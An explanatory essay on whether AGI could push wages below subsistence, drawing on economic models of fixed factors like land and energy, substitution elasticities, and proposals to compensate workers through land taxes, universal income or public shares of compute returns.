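When AI learned the second task in the two-task economy, the wage likewise fell sharply but stayed above its level without compute. In the example with robots and tools, people without tools could produce nothing, so the guarantee would be worthless to them.

Workers could keep their old wage by withdrawing from the automated economy with the capital they now use, but the capital's owners would have to agree. In Korinek and Suh's model, with capital still at 4.6 units, full automation raises the owners' income from 0.73 to 2.30 while wages fall from 1.40 to 0.50. Total income rises by 0.66, so workers would gain if they owned the capital in equal shares, but those who owned none would lose almost two thirds of their income.

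## Whether wages could fall below subsistence

In Korinek and Suh's main model, wages fall to 0.50 and stay there, because an economy with constant returns can add any number of machines without lowering wages further. Wages would fall further only if some other input became scarce as the number of AI workers grew. Barnett argues that equipment might become scarce first, and that land and energy eventually would.

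### From scarce equipment to scarce land

Barnett starts from the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ. L is labor, K is capital, and A is the level of technology. The wage is the exponent a times output per worker. AGI counts as labor because it can do everything workers do, so adding many AI workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too.

In the short run, capital might not keep up with the number of AI workers, which can grow as fast as factories produce the hardware. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the US railroad network would take far longer because of the permits alone. If a, the exponent on labor, is 0.6 and b, the exponent on capital, is 0.4, ten times as much labor working with the same capital cuts the wage by 60%.

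Barnett concedes that this version is imprecise, since AI workers would also build railroads and make discoveries. If capital grew tenfold as well, the wage in the example would return to its old level, and better technology would push it higher. He considers it plausible that wages will rise for many years after AGI is widely used.

His long-run pessimism rests on two further claims. The first is that innovation must eventually slow. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The second is that land and energy are fixed factors, meaning inputs that investment cannot expand. When they run short, doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output, so each worker produces less. Farmland was the fixed factor before the Industrial Revolution, when technology improved so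 slowly that population growth kept pushing wages back to subsistence.

In a Malthusian economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarcer. AI workers do not need food, and their owners will keep adding more until the next one would earn less than it costs to run. That cost could be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. Barnett expects it to be lower even if AI hardware is no more energy-efficient than a brain, because people get tired and lose concentration.

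A rough calculation suggests that wages could fall below subsistence. An adult's body uses about 100 watts, day and night. Suppose an AI uses the same power, works at the same speed as a person, and costs nothing but its energy. A person competing with it for eight hours of work could earn only enough to buy the energy the AI uses in those hours, which is a third of what the person's body uses in a day. People also need their energy as food, and growing food takes much more land than collecting the same energy with solar panels.

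### How much scarce land lowers wages

Scarce land may have a weak or very strong effect on wages. In a hypothetical example that adds land to the Cobb-Douglas formula, landowners receive 10% of all income. If labor and capital both grow tenfold without new technology, output grows about eightfold and wages fall by about 21%. Each further tenfold expansion cuts wages by another 21%, so a 90% cut takes a ten-billion-fold expansion. A 26% improvement in technology would offset the first tenfold expansion.

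Subsistence wages look remote by that measure, which compares wages with output as a whole, including software and films. But people need food and shelter to stay alive, and both require land. In the same example, the first tenfold expansion raises rents about eightfold and lowers wages, so an hour's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. Wages could therefore fall below subsistence long before they had lost 90% of their value in terms of average output. Better farming could prevent this by growing the same food on much less land.

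Cobb-Douglas also assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Landowners then receive 10% of income however scarce land becomes. With an elasticity of 0.5, their share rises to 53% after a tenfold expansion, and output can never exceed ten times its original level. Extra workers soon add almost nothing:

| Labor and capital | Wage if the elasticity is 1 | Wage if the elasticity is 0.5 |
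|---|---|---|
| Original level | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 79% | 28% |
| 23 times | 73% | 10% |
| 100 times | 63% | 0.8% |

Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of this elasticity for energy and other natural resources are often well below 1 over short periods but rise considerably over longer ones. They doubt that a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that share is not rising appreciably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare earth metals are present at low concentrations throughout the crust, so anyone with enough energy can extract more.

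These figures are reassuring about the next decade or two. But if energy use grew 18% a year, as fast as the economy does after AGI in Korinek and Suh's model, it would increase 5,000-fold in about fifty years. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the less useful today's small resource share is for predicting wages later this century.

### Two models with a fixed factor

Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as minerals or energy, to their model and give it 10% of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages would otherwise keep rising, but with the fixed factor they peak after about 10 years. After 25 years labor is no longer scarce, even though AI never automates every task. The fixed factor makes each new machine less profitable than the last, so investment slows while automation continues.

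In the long run, the wage falls to 0.14, the lowest return that investors will accept on a machine. Of that, 0.04 compensates savers for waiting and 0.10 covers wear. People then earn what it costs to own a machine that could replace them. This resembles Barnett's floor, except that it depends on the cost of the machine instead of the cost of its energy.

Korinek and Suh hold technology constant in this extension, apart from automation. In their other extension, automated research raised wages. They expect it to matter here too, and they expect fixed factors to hold back research eventually, but they do not model automated research and fixed factors together.

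Trammell and Korinek combine a fixed factor with improving technology and find that the improvement may not help workers. If people and machines are perfect substitutes and technology raises the productivity of both equally, investors build more machines until the return on capital falls back to its old level. Output keeps growing, but wages stagnate. If only the machines improve, wages fall toward zero.

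Suppose land is scarce and a machine has to earn $1,400 a year to be worth owning. If it does one person's work, the wage is $1,400. If a later machine at the same price does the work of ten people, investors keep adding machines until each earns only $1,400 again, and the wage falls to $140. Under constant returns, as in the two-task economy, the better machine could go on earning ten times as much, and the wage need not fall.

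Wages can still rise if machines are not perfect substitutes for people. When only machines improve, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is less than 1 divided by the resource share. The elasticity has to be below 20 if the resource share is 5%, and below 10 if the share is 10%. Even a modest lasting difference between people and machines would satisfy this condition. That difference might exist because some customers want a human musician or nurse. It would protect average pay, but not necessarily the pay of a clerk.

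### Barnett's odds

In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are personal guesses, not results from a model. He did not go higher partly because new technology may keep making human work more valuable, laws may protect workers from competition, and consumers may prefer to hire people. He also expects people to be slow to trust AI with management and government.

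The arguments support the direction of these forecasts better than their dates. Productivity cannot grow for 30,000 years, but it could still grow for the next hundred, unless AI speeds up innovation so much that discoveries soon run out. The limits to innovation are probably much further off than 2045, so the 2045 figure has to rest mainly on the shortage of equipment. Barnett thinks faster innovation could outweigh that shortage.

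Whether AI is counted as labor or capital makes little difference to whether wages could collapse. Korinek and Suh count it as capital, and wages in their model still collapse. Economists also count power looms and trains as capital, and two centuries of adding capital have raised wages, even though these machines replaced some workers. Older machines raised wages because they needed people to run them or created other work that only people could do. AGI, by definition, could do both kinds of work itself.

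Businesses could still have customers if nobody earned enough to eat, because they could sell to governments, to each other and to people with income from property. Production could continue while people without property went hungry. An economy near the limits of technology would be extremely rich, but wages would still matter to people with no other source of income.

### Income without wages

Restrepo gives a reason to expect that other income would be large. His proof that total wages cannot fall below their level without compute fails when land is scarce, but it still works if workers who leave the AI economy take their share of the land with them. The AI economy would then lose the rent on that land as well as their wages, so wages and rent together must be at least as high as they were without AI. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

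Korinek and Suh's formulas show how unevenly that income could be divided. The figures below are for one worker and one unit of land, with the starting values of their main model and 10% of income going to land.

| | Output | Wage | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capital | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Start | 1.85 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Long run after AGI | 18,300 | 0.14 | 1,830 |

Wages and rent together rise from 0.50 without capital to 1,830, but the wage alone falls from 0.45 to 0.14. A worker who owned an average plot of land would be rich, but a worker without land could spend their entire wage on rent and get less than a ten-thousandth of that plot.

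A small tax on land rent could close much of this gap. About 0.05% of the rent would bring the worker back to the 1.09 they earned at the start. Covering food and housing would take more, because rent per unit of land has risen roughly ten-thousandfold, but 1% of the rent would still pay for a hundredth of an average plot. Landowners cannot reduce the supply of land in response, so the tax need not shrink the economy.

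Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analyze this kind of compensation in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). When a technology replaces workers, some of the gains go to its inventors and some to the owners of inputs whose prices rise. Without compensation, some people would be poorer, but total output grows, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that, under plausible conditions, governments could pay for this with taxes that do not discourage production.

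They also consider superintelligent machines that compete with people for scarce resources, and warn of a return to the subsistence economy Thomas Malthus described. Compensation would then have to keep up with the price of those resources. A payment that matched a person's old wage could become worthless if AI owners bid up the price of farmland.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers but still needs others to build it, and a tax on the builders' rising wages compensates the workers AI replaces. In the model, keeping the replaced workers' consumption at its old level requires a tax rate that rises at first and later falls as the economy grows, while keeping their share of national income requires a rate that keeps rising. AGI would leave no indispensable workers to tax, so governments would need to tax capital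 or land.

### People who own nothing

Barnett himself expects most people to do well. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse while living standards soar. They have a stake in this optimistic answer because their company, Mechanize, works on automating labor, and they write that they want to bring this future about as soon as possible.

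One analysis compares humanity after AGI to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce. Migrants do most of the work, while citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. By its calculation, if AI raised US output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

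Qatar shows that a population can live well without doing most of the work, but only citizens qualify for most government benefits there. The US calculation also assumes that tax revenue would keep pace with output. The federal government now raises much of its revenue by taxing wages, so Congress would have to replace those taxes as wages collapsed.

Barnett and colleagues expect most families to be safe because they own a house or a pension fund, and even a little capital should be enough in a much richer world. Whether it is enough depends on when wages fall. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor, capital eventually earns 4% a year after depreciation, or $400 on $10,000. Small savings would support a family only if they had grown enormously during the boom, and a family that had to spend them when its wages fell would miss most of that growth.

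The three concede that people who own almost nothing might live dreary lives or even starve, but they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. They argue that if the rich could block redistribution, progressive taxes would have disappeared long ago.

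This evidence comes from a time when governments and employers needed workers, who could strike and whose taxes paid for the state. After AGI, people without property would still have their votes but could no longer threaten to stop working. In his earlier essay, Barnett did not rule out that people would eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. If that happened, they could not rely on wages instead.

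Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income from compute through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. A public stake would give people a claim to those returns that did not depend on their savings, though a government could still take it away. Either policy would leave out people in countries with little compute, unless richer countries chose to share. Rich countries now spend well under 1% of their national income on foreign aid.
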